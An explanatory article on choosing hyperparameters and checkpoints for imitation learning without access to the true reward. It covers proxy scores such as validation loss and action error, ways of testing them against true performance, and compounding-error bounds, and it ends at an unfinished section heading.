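# Choosing hyperparameters for imitation learning without the true reward

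## Imitation learning and the problem of tuning it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm, a simulated walking body or a video game character, learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. Reinforcement learning instead trains agents by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number the environment returns after each action to measure how well the task is going. Writing a good reward is often the hardest part of training an agent this way, and demonstrating the task is sometimes easier. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the designer has to turn preferences into a mathematical function, the optimiser may exploit that function in unintended ways, and trial and error on a real machine can be costly or unsafe.

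Imitation learning algorithms have many hyperparameters, and their results depend heavily on the values chosen. The obvious way to compare two values is to see which one leads to more reward. Researchers can usually do this because they work in simulators with a built-in reward, but an engineer who turned to imitation because no reward existed cannot.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and π(a | s) denotes the probability of taking action a in state s. For a robot arm, the state might include joint angles and a camera image, and the action might be a target position for the gripper. When the policy is run, the agent begins in a starting state, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to the next state, and the process repeats until the episode ends.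 One such episode is called a rollout, and its sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, describe this arrangement as a Markov decision process. It has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a rule for how the state changes after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In imitation learning the last two may well exist, but the learner has no access to them. The true reward is the environment's own score of the task, or its success signal. A simulated runner may earn a little for every step forward, while an arm that has to put a ball in a cup may earn 1 at the end or nothing. Adding up the rewards of an episode of T steps gives the return:

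R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r_(T−1)

Reinforcement learning maximises the average of this quantity, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains. During training, γ is usually slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less, while evaluation usually uses γ = 1, which gives the plain sum of the rewards.

Demonstrations are records of an expert's behaviour, stored as observations paired with actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, names three sources: a person who steers the agent by remote control, a hand-written controller, and a policy trained earlier. Researchers often use the third. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, first trained expert policies by reinforcement learning on the true reward of each simulated task, and then sampled demonstrations from those experts. The true reward was therefore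 available in the same software, which partly explains why people use it to tune hyperparameters.

### Three families of algorithms

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset and trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. For continuous actions, such as joint torques, the usual loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. For discrete actions, such as button presses, it is −ln π(a | s), which is large when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a low probability. Gradient descent lowers the average loss, and the agent never has to act in the environment during training. But the policy has trained only on states that the demonstrator visited, so when it acts after training, a small mistake can take it to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. The mismatch between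 the states it trained on and the states it reaches is called covariate shift, and the resulting drift is called compounding error.

Adversarial imitation lets the agent act while it learns. In the version that Ho and Ermon introduced, known as GAIL, each training iteration has three steps. The current policy produces some rollouts. A second network, the discriminator, then trains as a classifier on pairs of states and actions, some from the rollouts and some from the demonstrations, and outputs D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward −ln(1 − D). A pair with D = 0.3 earns 0.36 and a pair with D = 0.7 earns 1.20, so the policy moves towards behaviour that the classifier takes for the expert's. Then the classifier retrains. In an illustration by Santana, the learner's improved behaviour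 scores 0.7 before that update and 0.5 after it. At 0.5 the reward is 0.69, down from 1.20, though the behaviour has not changed at all. (Anyone comparing code should check the labels: Ho and Ermon's own discriminator outputs high values for the learner and low ones for the expert, the reverse of most later implementations.)

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) introduced PWIL, which drops the discriminator and builds its reward from the Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to reshape one distribution into another. In the paper's analogy, each state–action pair in the demonstrations is a hole and each pair the agent produces is a pile of earth. The total volumes match, and the work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Finding the plan that takes the least work requires the whole episode, so PWIL uses a greedy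 plan that moves each new pile at once to the nearest holes that still have room. The greedy plan can take more work than necessary (7 instead of 5 in a toy case with three piles and three holes), so its total is an upper bound on the distance. If a single step takes work c, its reward is 5·exp(−5·T·c / √d), where T is the length of the episode and d is the number of state and action dimensions together. This formula stays fixed during training, but the reward for a given action still depends on which holes the earlier steps of the same episode have filled.

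### Configurations, seeds and checkpoints

Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the size of the networks and how strongly to penalise an overconfident discriminator. One complete choice of them is a configuration. Adversarial imitation learning has a large space of configurations. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in a single agent, varied 57 hyperparameters in a first sweep and trained over 500,000 agents in all, ranking configurations by the environment's reward. Some of the good values are hard to guess. The best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times smaller than the one for the reinforcement learning agent, and how observations were rescaled often mattered more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. The choices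 also interact, so tuning them one at a time can mislead.

Seeds and checkpoints further multiply the candidates. A seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, which determines the networks' initial weights and the order of the data. The same configuration can give a good policy with one seed and a poor one with another. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and early stopping means keeping an intermediate checkpoint instead of the last. A modest search with 25 configurations, 3 seeds and 20 checkpoints per run produces 1,500 policies to choose from. At 50 rollouts each, the number Orsini and colleagues used per evaluation, measuring them all would take 75,000 rollouts, which is routine in a fast simulator but impractical on a robot.

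Sampling a good configuration is easier than identifying it without the true reward. Orsini and colleagues point out that 13 random configurations have roughly an even chance of including at least one from the top 5%, since the chance that all 13 miss the top 5% is 0.95¹³, or about 0.5.

The standard way to choose hyperparameters in supervised learning is to split the data into three parts, fit the model on the first, choose the hyperparameters and stopping point by the error on the second (the validation set), and report the error on the third (the test set). This works for an image classifier because the validation images resemble those it will classify later, and the error on them is close to what the user cares about. Behavioural cloning looks like supervised learning, so people use the same method. Ho and Ermon trained their cloning baseline on 70% of the data and ended training when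 the error on the other 30% stopped falling. This error is the validation loss, which is the policy's training objective computed on demonstrations kept out of training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes it as the standard offline signal for choosing checkpoints.

Neither condition is safe to assume for a policy, however. The states it meets depend on its own earlier actions, and agreeing with the demonstrator is only a means to completing the task. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, reports a case where selecting by validation loss fails. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates and had more than doubled by the end of training, while the success rate rose from zero to 10%. Stopping at the minimum would therefore have returned a policy that never succeeded.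 The dataset was small and the final success rate was still low, so this case doesn't show that validation loss is a poor guide in general, only that it shouldn't be trusted without checking.

### Why the true reward is off limits

If the environment's reward were available for tuning, it could be used for training. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) focus on this contradiction in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, the first large comparison of ways to choose hyperparameters without the reward. They observe that most of the imitation literature had tuned on the reward anyway. A project that has both demonstrations and a reward is doing reinforcement learning with demonstrations, a different problem with different methods. Reward leakage is any use of the true reward to design, tune or stop a method said not to need it. It can be openly reported, as in *A Comparison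 of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), where an automatic search kept the hyperparameters that gave the highest average reward over 10 rollouts at any of 10 points in training.

This argument works for a reward that a computer can evaluate millions of times, but much less well for a person who watches a robot and notes whether the cup is on the shelf. A few dozen such notes may be enough to choose between three finished policies, but they would be far too few to train one. Dadashi and colleagues gave their agents a million steps of interaction on most tasks, and two and a half million on the hardest. Using a little true evidence to choose a policy is therefore consistent with having no reward for training, provided that researchers and engineers count that evidence among the method's requirements. Hussenot and colleagues set aside tasks where a human can supply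 a success signal cheaply and concentrate on those where the signal is missing, too expensive or likely to bias the choice. Measuring a policy's true return for reporting, after the choice is final, leaks no information into that choice.

### The selection problem

Training leaves a set of candidate policies Π = {π₁, …, π_N}. Each has a true performance J(π), which is its expected return under the true reward or, for tasks that simply succeed or fail, its success rate. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, a method for choosing checkpoints of robot policies, use the second form: J(π) is the probability that a rollout reaches a successful state within the time limit. The person choosing may not look at J. What they have is some permitted information I and a rule S(π; I) that turns it into a number for each policy. They select

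π̂ = the policy in Π with the highest S(π; I)

and hope that J(π̂) is close to the best J in the set. The number S is a proxy score, a name that covers anything used in place of the true reward to rank policies. The shortfall, the best J in the set minus J(π̂), is the selection regret.

A proxy score only has to rank the policies correctly, not estimate J, and for the final pick only the top of the ranking matters. An excellent policy can score 0.2 as long as every worse policy scores lower. The ranking can go wrong when candidates are scored in different units. Checkpoints from one cloning run share a loss function, so their validation losses at least measure the same quantity. But the losses of a policy trained on squared error and one trained on −ln π(a | s) can't be compared directly, and neither can scores from the different discriminators of two adversarial runs. A score can therefore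 rank the checkpoints within a run quite well and still not show which run was better.

Everything then turns on what I may contain. Four levels cover the cases that come up in practice.

| Level | Permitted information | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstrations only | Validation loss, action error, corrected action-error scores |
| 2 | Demonstrations, plus rollouts without reward | State divergence, discriminator outputs, imitation return |
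| 3 | Reward on other tasks | Reusing the configuration that did best on similar tasks, ranking policies in a simulator |
| 4 | A few success labels on this task | Short trials of a few finalists, statistical tests that stop early |

At level 1, the policy is not run in the environment. One feeds it recorded observations and examines its outputs, for example by measuring the action error, the distance between its actions and the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues' score belongs to this level because it uses only each policy's predictions on held-out successful trajectories. Level 2 lets the policy act but keeps the reward hidden. State divergence measures the distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations, and imitation return is the total learned reward per episode, computed by the imitation algorithm. This level adds little work for adversarial imitation and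 PWIL, which already produce rollouts during training, but much more for behavioural cloning on a real robot. Once a person is there to reset the scene after each attempt, recording whether the attempt succeeded takes almost no extra effort, so on hardware the practical choice is often between level 1 and level 4.

Level 3 does not necessarily include level 2, since copying a configuration from another task requires no rollouts on this one. Simulators of the same task also belong to level 3, though the fit is imperfect. They use the right reward but only approximate the real environment, so a ranking made in simulation is only as reliable as that approximation. Some evaluation methods combine simulated rollouts with a smaller number of real ones, and so use both levels 3 and 4.

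True returns come in arbitrary units, which makes averages across tasks meaningless until someone rescales them. The usual remedy is the normalised return, on which a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1:

normalised return = (R − R_random) / (R_demonstrator − R_random)

Suppose random actions earn 20 per episode on some task, the demonstrator earns 3,520, and the policy under test earns 2,820. The policy's normalised return is (2,820 − 20) / (3,520 − 20) = 0.8. If the best candidate in the set has a normalised return of 0.95 but this policy has the best proxy score and is selected, the selection regret is 0.15. A policy that beats its demonstrator has a normalised return above 1, and one that does worse than random actions falls below 0, as did two older methods that Ho and Ermon ran on Ant, a simulated four-legged body.

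The scale is linear in reward, so equal steps on it may not be equal improvements in the behavior people care about. Other papers had counted a return of 5,000 on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, as solving the task. Dadashi and colleagues point out that a policy with that return is standing, and that the body runs only above 7,000. If the demonstrator's return were 7,000 and the return from random actions were near zero, standing still would score about 0.7.

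## Testing a proxy score against true performance

Testing whether a proxy score works requires the true reward, which the proxy's eventual users won't have. Researchers therefore test proxies on benchmarks, usually simulated tasks with a built-in reward. They train many policies, score each one with the proxy while the reward is hidden, select a policy based on those scores, and then check how it performs on the true reward. The result applies to a new task only to the extent that the task and its candidate policies resemble those in the benchmark.

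### Simulating the person who has to choose

Hussenot and colleagues designed their test around a hypothetical user. They trained three algorithms (behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL) on nine simulated tasks, five in which a body has to hop, walk or run and four in which a robot hand has to handle an object. For each task and algorithm pair, they trained 100 random configurations with five seeds each, for a total of 500 agents. They measured the true return and every proxy 20 times during each training run, using 50 rollouts for most of these measurements.

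To simulate a user who can try only 25 configurations, Hussenot and colleagues drew 25 of the 100 at random, picked the final policy with the best proxy score and recorded its true return. They repeated the draw 20 times for each seed, which gave them 100 simulated users, and reported the average and quartiles of the results. They also picked policies by true return, which sets a ceiling for every proxy. The 100 users aren't independent, because two draws of 25 from the same 100 configurations have about six in common. The spread across users therefore probably understates how much the result would change with a fresh set of agents.

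This kind of test directly measures the outcome of a choice. Many papers instead report how well the proxy's ranking agrees with the true ranking, and there are several ways to measure that agreement.

### The measures, and the question each one answers

The most common is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Rank the policies by true performance and again by proxy score, and let d be the difference between a policy's two ranks. With n policies and no ties,

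ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when the proxy score and true performance give the same ranking, −1 when one ranking reverses the other, and 0 when there is no overall tendency either way. If the proxy is an error, where lower is better, a useful one has a ρ near −1, unless the researchers flip its sign first, as Kim and colleagues do. Pearson's r uses the raw values instead of the ranks to measure how close the points lie to a straight line, but selection doesn't require a linear relationship.

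ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn good policy has a better proxy score than a randomly drawn poor one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Hussenot and colleagues set the threshold between good and poor policies at 75% of the expert's performance.

Other measures concern only the top of the ranking. Selection regret is the true performance of the best candidate minus that of the candidate with the highest proxy score. Hit@K is the share of test runs in which the truly best policy is among the K with the highest proxy scores. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) uses regret@k, which is the best true performance in the whole set minus the best among the k policies with the highest proxy scores. It suits someone who can measure the true performance of k finalists and keep the best one.

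Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* to judge how well simulators stand in for real robots. They criticised Spearman's ρ for ignoring the size of performance gaps. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ equally whether their success rates are 0.50 and 0.51 or 0.2 and 0.8, though the smaller gap may be noise. MMRV compares each policy with those the proxy ranks on the wrong side of it and records the largest gap in true performance, or 0 if there are none. The score is the average of these values over all policies, and lower is better.

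Two proxies can have the same Spearman correlation with true performance even when one ranks the best policy first and the other ranks the worst first. In one example, five policies have success rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Proxy X ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and proxy Y ranks them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The squared rank differences are 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16 for X and 0 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 for Y. Each sum is 20, so both proxies have ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

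| Measure | Question | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | Does the ranking agree as a whole? | 0 | 0 |
| ROC-AUC (good = above 0.6) | Does a good policy usually outscore a poor one? | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Selection regret | How much performance does the pick cost? | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hit@1 | Is the pick the best policy? | 0 | 1 |
| Hit@2 | Is the best policy among the top two? | 1 | 1 |
| MMRV | How large are the worst ordering mistakes? | 0.56 | 0.40 |

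X ranks the worst policy first and the other four in the correct order. Deploying its top choice would lose 0.8 relative to the best policy, twice the average loss of 0.4 from a random pick. Y ranks the best policy first and the rest in reverse order, so deploying its top choice would lose nothing. A user who can try the top two policies on the real task would also lose nothing with X, because it ranks the best policy second. The ROC-AUC depends on the threshold for counting a policy as good. At a threshold of 0.8, only one policy qualifies, and X gets 0.75 while Y gets 1.

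Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, report a milder case from simulated robot tasks. They compared the plain action error with a version that covers only the moments that decide the task. On five policies that differed in the size of the network component that outputs actions, both scores had a rank correlation of −0.70 with success. The restricted version picked the best policy, while the plain one picked a policy 2.9 percentage points worse. (Neither correlation is strong evidence. With only five policies, a random ranking does at least that well about 12% of the time.)

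Readers also need something to compare a regret value with. Paine and colleagues plot it beside the regret of the median policy. Kim and colleagues divide it by the gap between the best and worst candidates, which puts tasks on a common scale but can exaggerate small differences. If all candidates succeed between 90% and 92% of the time, picking the worst gives the maximum normalised regret of 1, even though its success rate is only two percentage points below the best.

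These measures usually define true performance as average performance. Where safety matters, *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) suggests versions based on CVaR (the average over only the worst outcomes), because a policy with a good average may still occasionally fail badly.

### How a correlation comes to look better than it is

A useless proxy score can correlate highly with true performance when the test pools policies trained on different amounts of data. This table shows an invented example in which a researcher trains four seeds on 10 demonstrations, four on 50 and four on 200. Each cell gives the proxy score, then the success rate.

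| Demonstrations | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | ρ within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0.26 → 0.15 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.40 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.45 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0 |

Across all 12 policies ρ is 0.90, but within every row it is 0. The pooled correlation arises only because more demonstrations raise both the score and the success rate. Ranking the policies by the number of demonstrations alone gives a ρ of 0.95. If someone trains four seeds on all 200 demonstrations and keeps the one with the highest score, that policy succeeds 80% of the time, 10 percentage points less than the best seed. A seed picked at random falls 7.5 points short on average.

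To test whether the correlation holds within rows, one can subtract each row's mean score from its scores and its mean success rate from its success rates, recompute ρ, and compare it with the ρ values obtained after shuffling the values within rows. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* applied this check to real data, and the correlation disappeared.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) addressed the same problem using over 10,000 image classifiers. They varied one hyperparameter at a time with the other six fixed, computed Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) in each small group, and averaged the results. A hypothetical score that captures only a network's depth, and is random between networks of equal depth, has a τ of 0.362 when all the models are pooled but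 only 0.11 on this average.

Pooling policies can even hide a correlation that runs in the wrong direction. Across the 27 policies that Huang and colleagues tested, the plain action error had a ρ of −0.61 with success, which is negative, as it should be for an error. Among the five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, ρ was +0.90, so those with lower error tended to succeed less often. Among the five that differed only in training steps, ρ was −1.00.

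How to group policies when testing a proxy depends on which hyperparameters it will be used to choose. Policies should be grouped by amount of data, because it is already known which ones had more demonstrations. Network size may well be one of the hyperparameters to choose, and in that case policies with different network sizes should be in the same group, because the proxy has to rank them correctly.

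Barely trained checkpoints also inflate a correlation, because almost any score can distinguish them from finished policies. On a real robot, Kim and colleagues found a moderate correlation for one existing score, but it came mainly from the gap between early checkpoints and the rest, and the score did not usefully distinguish among the later ones. A starker example comes from machine translation, where researchers compare automatic scores with human ratings of whole translation systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined 22 English–German systems, two of them outliers. One automatic score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the outliers.

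The opposite test is to compare only candidates with similar scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) did this for ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, and the best estimate of its correlation with human judgement fell to near 0. Hussenot and colleagues' ranking test instead includes partly trained policies and rebalances the set so that returns are spread evenly from bad to good. A high value on this test means that a proxy tracks performance over the whole range, which is easier than choosing between finished policies. Their draws of 25 configurations are closer to the real problem of choosing hyperparameters.

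Mixing algorithm families affects the correlation in the same way as mixing amounts of data. If one algorithm beats another on both the proxy and the task, the pooled correlation will be high even if the proxy can't rank two policies from the same algorithm. Mixing can also lower the correlation, as Paine and colleagues found in offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from recorded actions and rewards without acting. They trained 256 policies per task with three algorithms and measured each policy over 100 rollouts. On simulated humanoids, the value estimates ranked one algorithm best when it was actually the worst. That algorithm made the correlation across all policies low on those tasks, even though re-estimated values ranked the other two algorithms' policies well, with correlations above 0.9 on most tasks.

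The "true" value is itself only an average over some number of rollouts. Noise in it pulls a correlation towards 0 on average, but a single small experiment can produce a high correlation by luck. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), which concerns scores for computer-generated text, makes this point and warns that a repeat could give a different result. Mathur and colleagues show how much a correlation can change when there are few candidates. For German–English translation, the score BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings over the systems ranked second to fifth, and perfectly negatively over the top four, although the two sets share three systems.

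If the proxy score and the true return are computed from the same rollouts, one unlucky fall worsens both and makes them appear to agree more closely than they do. Computing each from a separate batch avoids this.

Many proxies have settings of their own. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask of methods that tune other algorithms, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" Kim and colleagues found that their own score had an average rank correlation with success of 0.80 when they chose its settings separately for each task, and 0.69 when they used the same settings for every task. A user with no success labels on a new task should expect a correlation closer to 0.69.

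### Four selection jobs

A proxy score may be used to choose a stopping time, a configuration, a seed or an algorithm. Working well for one of these choices is weak evidence that it will work well for the others, because the candidates differ in different ways in each case.

When a proxy is used to choose the stopping time, the candidates are the checkpoints of a single run, so the measures should be computed within each run and then averaged across runs. Kim and colleagues did this in simulation with eight tasks, ten seeds per task, 12 checkpoints per run and 200 rollouts per checkpoint, or 192,000 rollouts in all. The baseline is to keep the last checkpoint. If performance rises steadily, a score that just increases with training time will have a ρ close to 1 but choose the same checkpoint as the baseline. Hussenot and colleagues report each proxy's result with and without early stopping,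 which allows this comparison.

Testing how well a proxy chooses configurations means comparing final policies that share an algorithm, a task and a dataset, with a random or default configuration as the baseline. In Hussenot and colleagues' draws, each candidate is one trained policy, so a proxy gets equal credit for finding a good configuration and for finding a lucky run of a mediocre one. That is fair if the user will deploy the selected policy, but if the user plans to retrain with the chosen configuration, perhaps on more data, the test should score the configuration's average performance over new seeds.

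A seed test compares policies trained with the same configuration and data but different random seeds. These policies often perform similarly, so the test needs more rollouts per policy than the other tests, and a high correlation across configurations is weak evidence that the proxy can rank seeds. The baseline is a seed picked at random.

A proxy score used to choose between algorithms favours any that were trained to optimise it. Behavioural cloning directly minimises action error. When Hussenot and colleagues treated the algorithm as another hyperparameter and selected by action error, performance was about the same as with cloning alone, even on tasks where another algorithm did better.

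## Action error on held-out demonstrations

Validation loss and action error are the easiest proxy scores to compute, because they need only recorded demonstrations. In Simon Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, scoring a finished checkpoint took between three minutes and just under an hour, depending on the policy.

### Two scores from the same recordings

The split between training and validation data has to keep each demonstration whole. Consecutive frames of a recording are nearly identical, so splitting frame by frame would fill the validation set with near-copies of the training data.

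Validation loss applies the policy's own training objective ℓ to the N held-out pairs of observation o and action a:

validation loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π; o, a)

Action error instead runs the policy as it would run on the robot and compares the actions that come out. Many current robot policies output a chunk, which is a short sequence of actions, and execute some or all of it before they take in a new observation. Cowling averages over the N scored frames, the H steps that the robot would execute before planning again, and the J joints:

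action error = (1 / (N·H·J)) · Σ |â − a|

Here â is the predicted position of a joint and a is the recorded one. Other papers use the squared difference or its square root, which gives large errors more weight.

H affects action error because actions further in the future are harder to predict. At 30 steps a second, one of Cowling's policies executes 3.3 seconds of motion per chunk and another executes 0.8 seconds, so the first will have a larger error even if it is no worse.

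Action error also depends on how consistent the demonstrator is. Suppose a demonstrator steers around an obstacle, passing 10 cm to the left half the time and 10 cm to the right the other half. A policy that always heads straight for the obstacle is 10 cm off on every held-out frame. A policy that picks a side at random matches the demonstrator half the time and is 20 cm off the other half, so its mean absolute error is also 10 cm. Mean squared error is 100 cm² for the policy that crashes and 200 cm² for the one that avoids the obstacle, so choosing by squared error would select the policy that crashes.

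### Diffusion and flow-matching policies

For a policy trained by regression, the two scores are close relatives. ACT, which predicts a chunk directly, trains on the absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions, so its validation loss is already an action error. Diffusion and flow-matching policies generate a chunk by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps, and their loss measures the cleaning. In diffusion, training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise z:

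noisy chunk = √w · A + √(1 − w) · z

The weight w varies at random from nearly 1 (a lightly corrupted chunk) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the noisy chunk, the observation and the noise level, and outputs an estimate ẑ of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between z and ẑ. Flow matching mixes the noise z and the chunk A linearly, (1 − τ)·z + τ·A, and the network predicts A − z, the direction from the noise to the chunk. Both losses measure how well the network denoises corrupted demonstrations, averaged over all noise levels, and neither uses the action that the policy finally outputs.

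Rearranging the diffusion formula shows that this average weights errors very unevenly. If the repaired chunk differs from the demonstrated one by d, the loss is d²·w/(1 − w). The same error adds 99·d² at w = 0.99, where the chunk is only lightly corrupted, and about 0.01·d² at w = 0.01. A network that has partly memorised its training set pulls a lightly corrupted chunk from an unfamiliar demonstration towards actions from that set, which raises the loss sharply. When the policy is running, though, the lightly noisy chunks are its own nearly finished outputs, and the same pull does much less harm.

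Cowling compared validation loss with action error on 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs. For ACT, both fell by a few per cent and then stayed flat. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA (a small flow-matching policy built on a pretrained vision-language model), validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every amount of training data, then rose to between two and five times that value. Their action error stayed roughly level when there were few demonstrations, but with 200 it fell by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended all of these runs a tenth of the way through, where action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. Cowling attributes the divergence to memorisation of the kind just described.

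### Why a policy can match the demonstrator and still fail

Both scores use states that the demonstrator reached, and the policy will reach others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on the damage. Each step of the task costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits in T steps. Then

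total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the demonstrator + ε·T²

If a policy's error rate is ε per step, the chance that it leaves the demonstrator's path during an episode of T steps is at most ε·T. Leaving the path loses at most 1 unit of reward per step for at most T steps, so the expected loss of reward is at most ε·T². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 100, which is also the most that any policy can lose in 100 steps. An error rate of 1% therefore guarantees nothing here, and the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T.

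The damage from a mistake depends on what happens after it. The policies below all have ε = 0.01 on the demonstrator's states, and each step off course carries a penalty of 1.

| What happens after a wrong action | Expected cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The policy is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| It stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| It never recovers; mistakes are equally likely at every step | 37 |
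| It never recovers; it always errs on the first step and would err on no other | 100 |

The second row comes from a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite. The last row reaches the bound exactly, because one fatal mistake and 99 correct steps give an average error of 1%. This failure is similar to that of a robot arm that never leaves its rest position, which was the most common failure in Cowling's study.

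Ross and colleagues also prove a smaller bound, u·T·ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. But this ε is the error on states the policy itself reaches, which held-out demonstrations don't measure.

Both bounds count exact matches, which suits button presses. A predicted joint torque almost never equals the demonstrator's to the last decimal, so for continuous actions ε is essentially 1 and the bounds say nothing. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure error as a distance instead. They construct a family of control problems in which a learner can bring its error on the demonstrator's states down to about ε, where ε shrinks as demonstrations are added. Yet for any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family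 has an expected extra cost of at least

c · min(1.05^T · ε, 1/(M·L²))

Here c is a constant, L limits how steeply the policy's output changes from state to state, and M limits how sharply it bends. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Since c has no stated value, these numbers indicate how fast the damage grows but not how large it is on any particular robot.

These problems are surprisingly well behaved. The demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the system is left alone or controlled by the demonstrator. The proof relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it faces, and the demonstrator's behaviour in one would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not match the demonstrations. In a simulation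 of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies taking random or zero actions made larger errors at first, but the errors did not accumulate and these policies ended up ahead of every learned one, even though selection by action error would have ranked them last.

The theorem covers only simple policies, which look only at the current state, respond smoothly to it and add the same noise everywhere. Diffusion policies and policies that execute chunks are not simple in this sense, and both did better than plain cloning in the simulation. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the surrounding states also prevent the blow-up. If the system is unstable on its own, there are problems that no algorithm can solve from demonstrations alone. If the learned policy keeps the system stable, its performance falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times the action error.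 Action error is then a reasonable guide, but recorded frames don't show which of these cases applies.

Compounding isn't the only difficulty. As Kim and colleagues point out, the policy can correct some deviations while others end the task, and an average counts them alike. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, a study of robot policies that use past observations, describe a block-sorting task that also requires pressing a button 5 mm deep. In 100 simulated trials one policy got the blocks into the right arrangement 99 times but succeeded only 13 times, and in 86 of its 87 failures the blocks had been in place. A few millimetres at one moment decided the result, and they barely register in an average over the whole episode. (Several newer scores try to repair this by weighting some moments more than others.)

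### The robomimic result

The best-known warning against choosing checkpoints by validation loss comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the study behind the robomimic benchmark. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained behavior-cloning policies with a memory of recent observations and tested checkpoints throughout training, with 50 simulated rollouts each. Choosing either the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the last checkpoint gave a success rate 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's, depending on the task.

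A validation set of 20 demonstrations might simply have been too small, so they repeated the experiment on two tasks with 30% of the 200 demonstrations held out. These are the averages over three seeds:

| Task | Best checkpoint | Checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square: fit a square nut over a rod | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Transport: two arms hand over a hammer | 64.0% | 0.7% |

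The loss was lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of 2,000, while success peaked much later and often kept rising as the loss rose. (The tasks were simulated. Cowling's summary of the result places it on a robot.)

The way the loss is calculated probably contributes to the rise in validation loss. These policies output a probability distribution over actions, and for a single bell curve of width σ, an error of e gives a loss of e²/(2σ²) + ln σ, plus a constant. Suppose further training cuts the error from 2 mm to 1.5 mm but also shrinks σ from 2 mm to 0.5 mm. The loss rises from 1.19 to 3.81 even though the actions have improved. Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the learned widths with a tiny fixed value during rollouts, so the validation loss depended partly on widths that the policy didn't use when it ran. They did not test how much of the rise this explains.

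Some researchers went back to selecting by reward. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) chose its cloning checkpoints by success rate over 30 simulated rollouts per epoch, because lower test error did not reliably mean more successes.

### 930 rollouts on a real arm

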